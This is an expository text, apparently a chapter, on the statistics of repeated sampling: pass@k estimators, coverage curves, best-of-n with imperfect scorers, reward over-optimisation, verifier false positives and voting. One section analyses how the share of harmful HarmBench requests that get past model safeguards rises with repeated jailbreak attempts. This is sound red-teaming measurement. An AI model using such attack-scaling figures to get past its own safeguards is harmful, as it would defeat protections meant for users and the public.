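Suppose 2 out of 10 programs are correct and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 56 of them include neither correct one. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value, which here is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The proof that this one is unbiased starts by numbering the programs from 1 to n before they are drawn. Any k of those numbers identify k independent attempts, so the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The share of choices in which all the programs fail is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), so the average of that share is also (1 − p)^k. Different choices can have programs in common, which makes their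 outcomes dependent, but dependence does not affect the average of a sum.

Chen and colleagues prove the same result with algebra. The number of correct programs equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), so the average of the ratio is

Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i).

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring out (1 − p)^k leaves the sum of C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i). These terms are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they add up to 1.

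Averaging over every possible choice of k programs also reduces noise. If p = 20% and there are ten programs, splitting them into two batches of five and averaging the two results estimates pass@5 with a standard deviation of 0.33. Averaging over all 252 possible sets of five reduces it to 0.29. Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, notes that no other unbiased estimator has a lower variance.

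Computing the formula directly can cause numerical trouble because the counts are enormous: C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. Chen and colleagues cancel the common factors first, which gives

1 − ∏ (1 − k/i), with i running from n − c + 1 to n.

In the example, the product is (1 − 5/10) × (1 − 5/9) = 0.22. The first factor is the chance that the five chosen programs leave out one of the correct programs, and the second is the chance that they also leave out the other, given that they left out the first. If fewer than k programs are incorrect, every choice of k programs includes a correct one, so the code returns 1 without computing the product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another stable version, which adds logarithms instead of multiplying.

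### Why the plug-in formula is too low

Putting the observed success rate c/n into the usual formula gives a plug-in estimate of 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For 2 correct programs out of 10, this puts pass@5 at 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, well below the unbiased estimate of 0.78.

The plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average because of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, as that of (1 − x)^k does between 0 and 1 when k is 2 or more. The average of c/n is p, so the average of (1 − c/n)^k is at least (1 − p)^k, and the plug-in method overestimates the miss rate on average.

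More intuitively, the plug-in formula gives the chance of success when drawing k programs from the n and putting each one back before the next draw. The same incorrect program can then come up twice and waste a draw. Five such draws from ten programs are all different only 30% of the time.

For a single result, the unbiased estimate is not always closer to the truth. If p is exactly 20%, the true pass@5 is 0.67, so after 2 successes in 10 the plug-in estimate is correct and the unbiased one is too high. The advantage appears only in the average over all the values that c might take:

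| Correct programs out of 10 | Chance if p = 20% | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | above 0.99 | above 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The bias of the plug-in estimate is roughly k(k − 1)p(1 − p)^(k−1)/(2n), so it shrinks as n grows. Chen and colleagues warn that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k, and that a model can seem better just because someone drew more samples. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for open models but 20 for models behind a paid interface. On a problem with p = 5%, the true pass@10 is 40.1%, but the plug-in estimate would average 33.6% with 20 samples and 39.4% with 200.

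Multiplying observed failure rates gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that every attempt fails when each rate comes from a separate set of runs. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) proves this for a score in which k different AI agents each make one attempt. The errors in the agents' failure rates are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The plug-in formula is biased because it multiplies one failure rate by itself k times, so the same error enters every factor.

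### Noise and the number of samples

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy, especially when c is 0 or 1. With one correct program, the estimate is k/n. For n = 200 and k = 100, the estimated pass@100 is 0 with no correct programs, 50% with one and 75% with two. For the HumanEval problem with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39%, but an estimate from 200 samples has a 37% chance of being 0 and a 37% chance of being 50%.

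The estimate can be 0 even when the true score is high. If each sample has a p = 1.5% chance of passing, pass@100 is 78%, but all 200 samples fail about 5% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.

Averaging over many problems removes much of this noise. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst case over all values of p and recommends drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k. In its settings, this keeps the 95% margin of error to at most 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems. The same noise per problem would give a margin of about 5 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems.

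The estimator needs n to be at least k, since 100 different programs cannot be chosen from 50. Every unbiased estimator has this limit, because the average of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. The two cannot be equal for every p if k is larger than n. Estimating pass@k for k larger than n therefore requires assumptions about how p varies between problems. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, makes such assumptions to pool information across problems when samples are scarce.

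### How temperature changes the score

A pass@k score also depends on the temperature. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures produce more varied programs, and that variety helps pass@k because only one program has to be correct.

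Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that this explanation is incomplete. On a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p for every k, so the temperature with the highest p is best for any number of independent attempts. The best temperature can change with k only because the score is an average over problems that respond differently to temperature.

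Jeong gives an invented example in which half the problems are easy and half are hard. At temperature t, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30t on the easy problems and 0.25 + 0.15t on the hard ones. The best temperature is 0 for one attempt, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 42.5% to 37.5%, because the easy problems lose more than the hard ones gain. With ten attempts, the model solves the easy problems more than 99% of the time at either temperature. Its success rate on the hard problems rises from 94% to 99%, which raises pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0%.

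The best temperature does not always rise with k. In a second invented example, it falls from 1 for a single attempt towards 0.42 for very many attempts. Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if a higher temperature helps hard problems proportionally more than easy ones (or harms them less) and the score has a single peak as temperature varies.

Orly and colleagues tested four models on coding, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single best temperature, and success rates fell on either side of it. The best temperature for k attempts depended mainly on questions that take about k attempts to solve, because within k attempts the model almost always solves much easier questions and almost never solves much harder ones, whatever the temperature. The best temperature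 for pass@1 therefore depends mostly on fairly easy questions, and the best for pass@100 depends mostly on questions with p near 1%.

Orly and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide the attempts among several temperatures. The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but choosing one temperature separately for each k gave most of that gain.

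## 2024 to 2026: coverage keeps rising while the chosen answer stops improving

The Codex experiments of 2021 used up to 100 samples per problem on HumanEval and 1,000 on APPS. In 2024 researchers used up to 10,000, and coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, kept rising on almost every task and model they tried. But a user usually wants one answer, and where there was no reliable way to check answers, the accuracy of the chosen one stopped improving after about 100 samples.

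### Ten thousand samples per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five tasks. The title refers to the infinite monkey theorem, that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually type any given text. Likewise, a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts, so the important measure is its coverage after a practical number of attempts.

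| Task | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 school-level word problems | The final answer matches the key |
| MATH | 128 harder word problems | The final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 formally stated theorems | The proof checker Lean accepts the proof |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming problems | The program passes hidden test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real issues from GitHub projects | The edited code passes the project's tests |

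On the first four tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from the open models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On SWE-bench Lite, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with software for browsing and editing code. Each attempt was a whole working session, so they stopped at 250 per issue.

The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. GPT-4o beat all three open models on every task when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts all three beat GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

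Some of the weakest models gained the most in relative terms. Coverage on CodeContests for Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% to 57%.

The exception was the Pythia family on CodeContests. Eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters solved no problems in 10,000 attempts at each, possibly because their training data contained less code. That many failures on a problem make a value of p above about 0.03% unlikely, though they do not prove that p was zero.

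Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. For a fixed amount of computation, the best model size depended on the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

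The single-attempt scores in these comparisons date from 2024, and newer models do much better on the first try. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks of 69.0% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for o3-mini, a later OpenAI model. The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures for both. As p approaches 1 on a task, extra attempts can add less to coverage.

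### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues looked for a formula that would describe how coverage c grows with the number of samples k. They chose

log c ≈ a × k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a × k^b).

Both constants are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The constant a is the logarithm of the curve's coverage for one sample, and b controls how quickly the gap to 100% shrinks. Many of the curves look nearly straight over several orders of magnitude when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of percentage points.

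The fit was good for most tasks and models but poor for some, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH. Brown and colleagues say that their curves are less exact than the scaling laws for training. A curve of this form through two of their MATH results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000, would give 11% for a single sample. Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed the same data in *When More Sampling Hurts* and reported an actual figure of 27%. With a negative b, the formula also always tends to 100%, so it cannot account for problems that a model can never solve.

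Models in the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. If one Llama model needed ten times as many samples to get from one level of coverage to another, the other Llama models needed roughly ten times as many too. Later work explains the slow growth by how difficulty varies between problems.

### From many answers to one

On GSM8K and MATH, a sample counts towards coverage if its final answer matches the answer key, but a user with a new problem has no key. Brown and colleagues therefore tested three ways of choosing an answer without a key: the most common final answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by reward scores.

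With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the accuracy of the chosen answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the selection method that improved most. All three selection methods levelled off at about 100 samples, although the paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred.

Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems to check whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses that no scorer could have recognised. More than 90% of the reasoning was valid. For the hardest problems it was valid in 11 cases out of 15, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. A better scorer would therefore usually have had valid reasoning to detect, at least on a relatively easy benchmark like GSM8K.

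Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected answer. Zhao and Ren model the gap by setting accuracy equal to coverage times a constant v, the chance of selecting a correct answer when the samples include one. With v = 0.88, accuracy can never exceed 88%. In the MATH results above, v (accuracy divided by coverage) fell from 49% at 100 samples to 42% at 10,000. We would expect this drop if the problems first covered at high sample counts have very few correct samples to find.

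### Best-of-n with a learned scorer

Best-of-n became common in research on language models before these measurements. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021), in which a model answered questions using a web browser, both scored outputs with a reward model. People compared pairs of outputs, and the reward model learned to give the preferred one a higher score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a model to judge whether a solution was correct. The paper called this model a verifier, but it ranked solutions by an estimate and could be wrong.

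If the scorer is a perfect verifier, best-of-n returns a correct answer whenever there is one, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A learned scorer can fall far short of this even if it makes very few mistakes. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 20% of draws and gives one particular wrong answer in 0.1% of them. The scorer's only error is to rate that wrong answer above everything else. Best-of-n then succeeds if the n draws include a correct answer and don't include the overrated one, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.799^n.

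| Number of answers | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with the flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 36.8% |

The flaw hardly matters with ten answers, but it ruins the method with 1,000. The chance that the overrated answer appears at least once follows the same formula as the chance of at least one success, and the method chooses that answer even if it appears only once.

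### How far selection moves the model

Choosing the best of n answers is equivalent to sampling from a new distribution in which high-scoring answers are more likely than in the original. Researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

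Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that each answer is very improbable. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its probability density is n × u^(n−1). The average of ln u under this density is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

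ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3 once n is large.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which several papers used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

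They also proved that the best of n answers beats a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n + 1). Without ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Nine answers are enough for a 90% win rate when ties are negligible. But the score used to pick the best answer also determines whether it wins, so a high win rate does not show that the answers are better by another standard.

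### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then used these small "proxy" models to choose answers in best-of-n and scored the chosen answers with the large "gold" model.

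The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results followed

R = d × (α − βd),

where R is the improvement in gold score over a single draw, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers settled on this formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on a run with up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

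Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so past the peak the score falls slowly as n increases. If the peak came at 100 answers, the score would return to its starting level at about five million.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. When a larger model generated the answers, best-of-n improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence.

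These results illustrate Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves, then the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly, because selection partly favors answers with lucky noise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different form or the proxies were wrong more systematically. The overrated answer in the table above is an example of systematic error.

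The experiment shows how a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, not from a person's judgement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a different scaling law that also accounts for the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

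### Guarantees and limits

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how bad the loss from an imperfect scorer can be. Let true quality range from 0 to 1, and let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on answers drawn from the model. Let C measure how rare good answers are. If the comparison is with a method that always returns one of the model's correct answers, C is 1/p. For n large enough relative to C, the expected shortfall of best-of-n is at most a constant times

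C × ln(1/ε)/n + √n × ε.

The term with n in the denominator reflects the risk that no good answer turns up, so it shrinks as n grows. The other term reflects the scorer's mistakes and grows with n. Its size follows from the union bound. An answer with probability q appears among n draws with probability at most nq, so best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely. The mean squared error on the chosen answer is therefore at most n × ε², and its square root is at most √n × ε.

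With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n cannot do better than this in general. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of √C × ε, because when correct answers are rare, a scorer can misjudge every one of them and still have a low average error. If only a fraction p of answers are correct, the scorer can give all the correct ones the lowest possible score and still have a mean squared error of only p.

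Best-of-n comes close to this limit on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. On these tasks, the risk of having no good answer falls as e^(−n/C), which approximates the miss rate (1 − p)^n. The user still has to choose n well, but in practice nobody knows p or ε for a new problem.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose computes a threshold from the samples and accepts a draw with a probability that increases with how far its score exceeds the threshold, so it does not always return the top-scoring answer. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, regardless of n. With that setting fixed, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows, but the user still has to find a good value for the setting.

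In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated 8,192 samples for each GSM8K problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, so the main practical reason to use the alternative is its performance with weak reward models.

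### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A test suite gives a verdict of pass or fail, so there is no highest score to chase. But it can still pass a wrong program. Let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes. On a problem with success probability p, each attempt produces a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p) × f. If f is the same for every attempt, the chance of at least one such answer in n attempts is

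1 − (1 − (1 − p) × f)^n.

When p and f are both 1%, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct program, and almost exactly the same chance of producing at least one wrong program that passes.

If any answer passes, a user who stops at the first one that does gets a correct answer with probability p/(p + (1 − p) × f), which is 50.3% here. Further attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change this probability. It depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. With the same tests, it would be 99% at p = 50% and only 9% at p = 0.1%.

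Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide whether a program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

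Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but were wrong. For several of them, a program that had passed those tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. No number of attempts could close that gap, because resampling until a program passes doesn't change how likely a passing program is to be correct.

False positives also became more common in later attempts, because the problems still unsolved after many tries are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval+. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with p = 87%, and the rest as hard, with p = 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table gives the probabilities for each attempt if all earlier attempts failed the tests.

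| Attempt | Problem is easy | Correct program | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after the second attempt, even if attempts cost nothing. In the actual data, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When wrong programs did little harm, the best limit was much higher for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed so much.

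### Why voting has a ceiling

Voting extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one, so it needs no scorer. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples with a given answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. With enough samples, the most probable answer therefore wins almost every time. Bay and Yearick conclude that voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. They call this share the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

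More votes can therefore make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% over many other answers. A vote over 100 samples picks the correct answer only about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 almost never does. Coverage on the same problem reaches 97% with ten samples.

However, the correct answer can win the vote with only 30% of the attempts if the errors are scattered. Bay and Yearick show how much this matters with existing samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that made 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88% with all 256 attempts, while the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45% after about 64. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems,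 so for most of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer was the most common one but not a majority.

Voting stopped improving because the model kept producing the same few answers. The 256 samples for a typical problem had about as much variety as 13 equally common answers. The plateau did not come from attempts influencing one another, since the success rate on a given problem barely varied across five separate sessions beyond the noise expected from sampling.

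The gap between coverage and voting accuracy is smaller when the model is good at the task. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage after 10,000 samples, and voting chose the correct answer on 87% of the problems.

### Combining votes and scores

Voting and learned scorers fail in different ways, and one can limit the damage from the other. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) discard answers that appear too rarely among the samples, then choose the highest-scoring answer from the rest. They prove that voting can fail no matter how many samples it uses, even when the votes are weighted by accurate scores, and that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer can get worse as n grows. Their method avoids both failures under certain assumptions, including that each problem has a single best answer.

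The filter works because a scorer with a low average error cannot be badly wrong about a common answer. An answer with probability q contributes q times its squared error to the average squared error, ε², so its own error is at most ε/√q. When n is large, discarding every answer that makes up less than 5% of the samples would almost always remove the overrated wrong answer in the example and keep a correct answer that makes up 20%. But it would also discard a correct answer whose probability is 1%, so the filter does not help with the rare successes that account for much of the late growth in coverage.

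Saad-Falcon and colleagues combine many weak scorers instead. Their system, Weaver, gives more weight to the scorers it estimates are more accurate, based mainly on how often they agree with one another. With Llama 3.3 70B generating the answers, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, about the same as o3-mini, and beat voting by 13.5%. A much smaller model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking answers by up to 99.97%.

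Weaver estimates the weights by assuming that the scorers make mistakes independently of each other, given whether the answer is correct. Iyengar's finding that a third of wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges suggests this is often untrue. The accuracy figures show the method can work anyway, but shared mistakes limit how much adding more scorers can help.

### Exact checkers

These limits on selection apply where nobody can check an answer reliably. In formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step, and Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as free of false positives. If any of 10,000 proofs is correct and Lean accepts it, the user can keep that one. Coverage on MiniF2F-MATH is therefore the success rate a user would get. A checker that occasionally rejects a good proof or runs out of time does less harm than one that accepts a bad proof, because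 another attempt may succeed.

The reply is weaker for code. Brown and colleagues treat test suites as automatic verifiers, so in their results every gain in coverage on CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite is a gain in problems solved. But they found faults in the tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next, so many attempts give faulty programs more chances to pass. Their results were similar without these issues. Brown and colleagues could check the tests for 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of them the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. Some of those problems allowed several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

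Better tests lower f and raise the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe, but only a check with no false positives removes it. Lean provides one for proofs written in its language, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that it cannot process every mathematical proof. Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean so that it can check solutions to more of them. Lean would then guarantee only the proof of the translated statement, so someone would still have to check that the translation was faithful.

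## December 2024 to 2025: attack data, and why averages rise more slowly than single cases

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards at least once keeps rising with the number of attempts, much as coverage does in mathematics and code. In both cases, the average rises far more slowly than the formula for a single request or problem would imply, mainly because some are much harder than others.

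### The same curve for mathematics and attacks

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed both kinds of data. The mathematics data were Brown and colleagues' results for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The attack data were Hughes and colleagues' results for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt.

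With one exception, the average success rate c after n attempts roughly followed

−ln c ≈ a × n^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. This is the curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted, with the signs written differently. When c is high, −ln c is almost the same as the average miss rate (at c = 95% it is 0.051), so the average miss rate also falls as a power law.

Under a power law, halving −ln c means multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/b). The table gives some of the fitted exponents.

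| Model | Task | Exponent b | Attempts needed to halve −ln c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | MATH | 0.194 | 36 times as many |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | MATH | 0.370 | 6.5 times as many |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harmful prompts | 0.256 | 15 times as many |
| GPT-4o | Harmful prompts | 0.395 | 5.8 times as many |
| GPT-4o mini | Harmful prompts | 0.492 | 4.1 times as many |

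On a single problem, the miss rate is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. At p = 1%, every 69 further attempts halve it, no matter how many have already failed. It is therefore puzzling that averaging such exponential curves can produce a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each problem and prompt separately, and found the exponential fall that the formula predicts. These plots are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers calculated each curve with Chen and colleagues' estimator, which uses only the numbers of attempts and successes. Unless there are very few successes, the estimator gives a nearly exponential curve regardless of the order in which the successes came. For the mathematics problems, a better reason to trust the formula is that Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently.

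The attack data are less clean because Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a prompt once an attempt succeeded and drew attempts in batches of 60. Stopping at a success tends to inflate the observed success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that calling the attempts independent is not fully correct, but they consider this a minor correction that affects neither of their theorems.

### Two groups of problems

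Suppose half the problems in a set have p = 50% and the other half have p = 0.1%. The mean of p is 25.05%.

| Attempts | Easy half solved | Hard half solved | Average | Formula applied to the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25.05% | 25.05% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 50.4% | 94.4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 81.6% | almost 100% |
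| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

After ten attempts the model has solved nearly all the easy problems and hardly any of the hard ones. The formula gives 94% because it applies p = 25% to every problem, though no problem in the set has that value. Between 10 and 100 attempts the average barely rises, which could wrongly suggest that the model has reached its limit.

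With more groups, the average rises more smoothly. With four equal groups at p = 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the average is 18.9% after 10 attempts, 43.5% after 100, 68.2% after 1,000 and 90.8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points because it raises one group's chance of success to nearly 100% and the next group's to about 63%. Many of Brown and colleagues' coverage curves rise in the same way.

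### Why spread lowers the average

Jensen's inequality, the reason that the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low, also explains this gap. Because (1 − p)^n is convex in p, the average miss rate is at least as high as the formula gives for the mean p. For two or more attempts, the two are equal only if every problem has the same p. (Unequal attempts at a single target have the opposite effect, as shown earlier.)

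For two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of p, because the average of (1 − p)² equals the square of the average of 1 − p, plus the variance of p. In the two-group example, the variance is 0.062. The formula gives 43.8% for two attempts, and the true average is 37.6%, which is 6.2 points lower.

Bay and Yearick prove that a wider spread with the same mean can only increase the gap. They measure the spread as the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p. This ratio is 0 if all problems are equally hard and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. In Brown and colleagues' data for two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, the ratio was between 0.41 and 0.61. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the mean was 27% and the ratio 0.48, so two attempts solve about 37% of the problems, while the formula gives 47%.

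*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns against applying the formula to an average over requests. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the same point about repeated security assessments. Using the mean difficulty when tasks vary gives an optimistic estimate, even if the attempts at each task are independent.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt. The formula applied to the mean p is correct for this attacker, because each attempt has the same overall chance of success, the mean of p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − mean)^n. In the two-group example, ten attempts at ten randomly chosen problems have a 94% chance of solving at least one, while ten attempts at one randomly chosen problem have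 only a 50% chance of solving it. ASR@n corresponds to repeated attempts at one problem, so it can understate the chance that an attacker who would accept any harmful answer will get one.

### Difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1

Now let p be uniform, meaning equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average miss rate after n attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

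The same result follows without calculus. Suppose p is a random number between 0 and 1, and each attempt gets its own random number from the same range and succeeds if that number is below p. All n attempts fail only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that every attempt fails is 1/(n + 1).

After 99 attempts, 1% of the problems are still unsolved. For a problem with the mean p of 50%, the chance of 99 failed attempts in a row is less than one in 10^29. The average unsolved share falls slowly because easy problems are solved early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), which is 50% for the first attempt, 33% after one failure and 1% after 98. This chance falls because the mix of unsolved problems changes, while each problem's p stays the same.

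If someone keeps trying each problem until it is solved, half the problems take one attempt, but the average number of attempts is infinite because the miss rate falls so slowly. The average is the sum of the miss rates after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts, or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that the average is also infinite whenever the exponent of the power law is below 1, which it describes as the more common case for language models.

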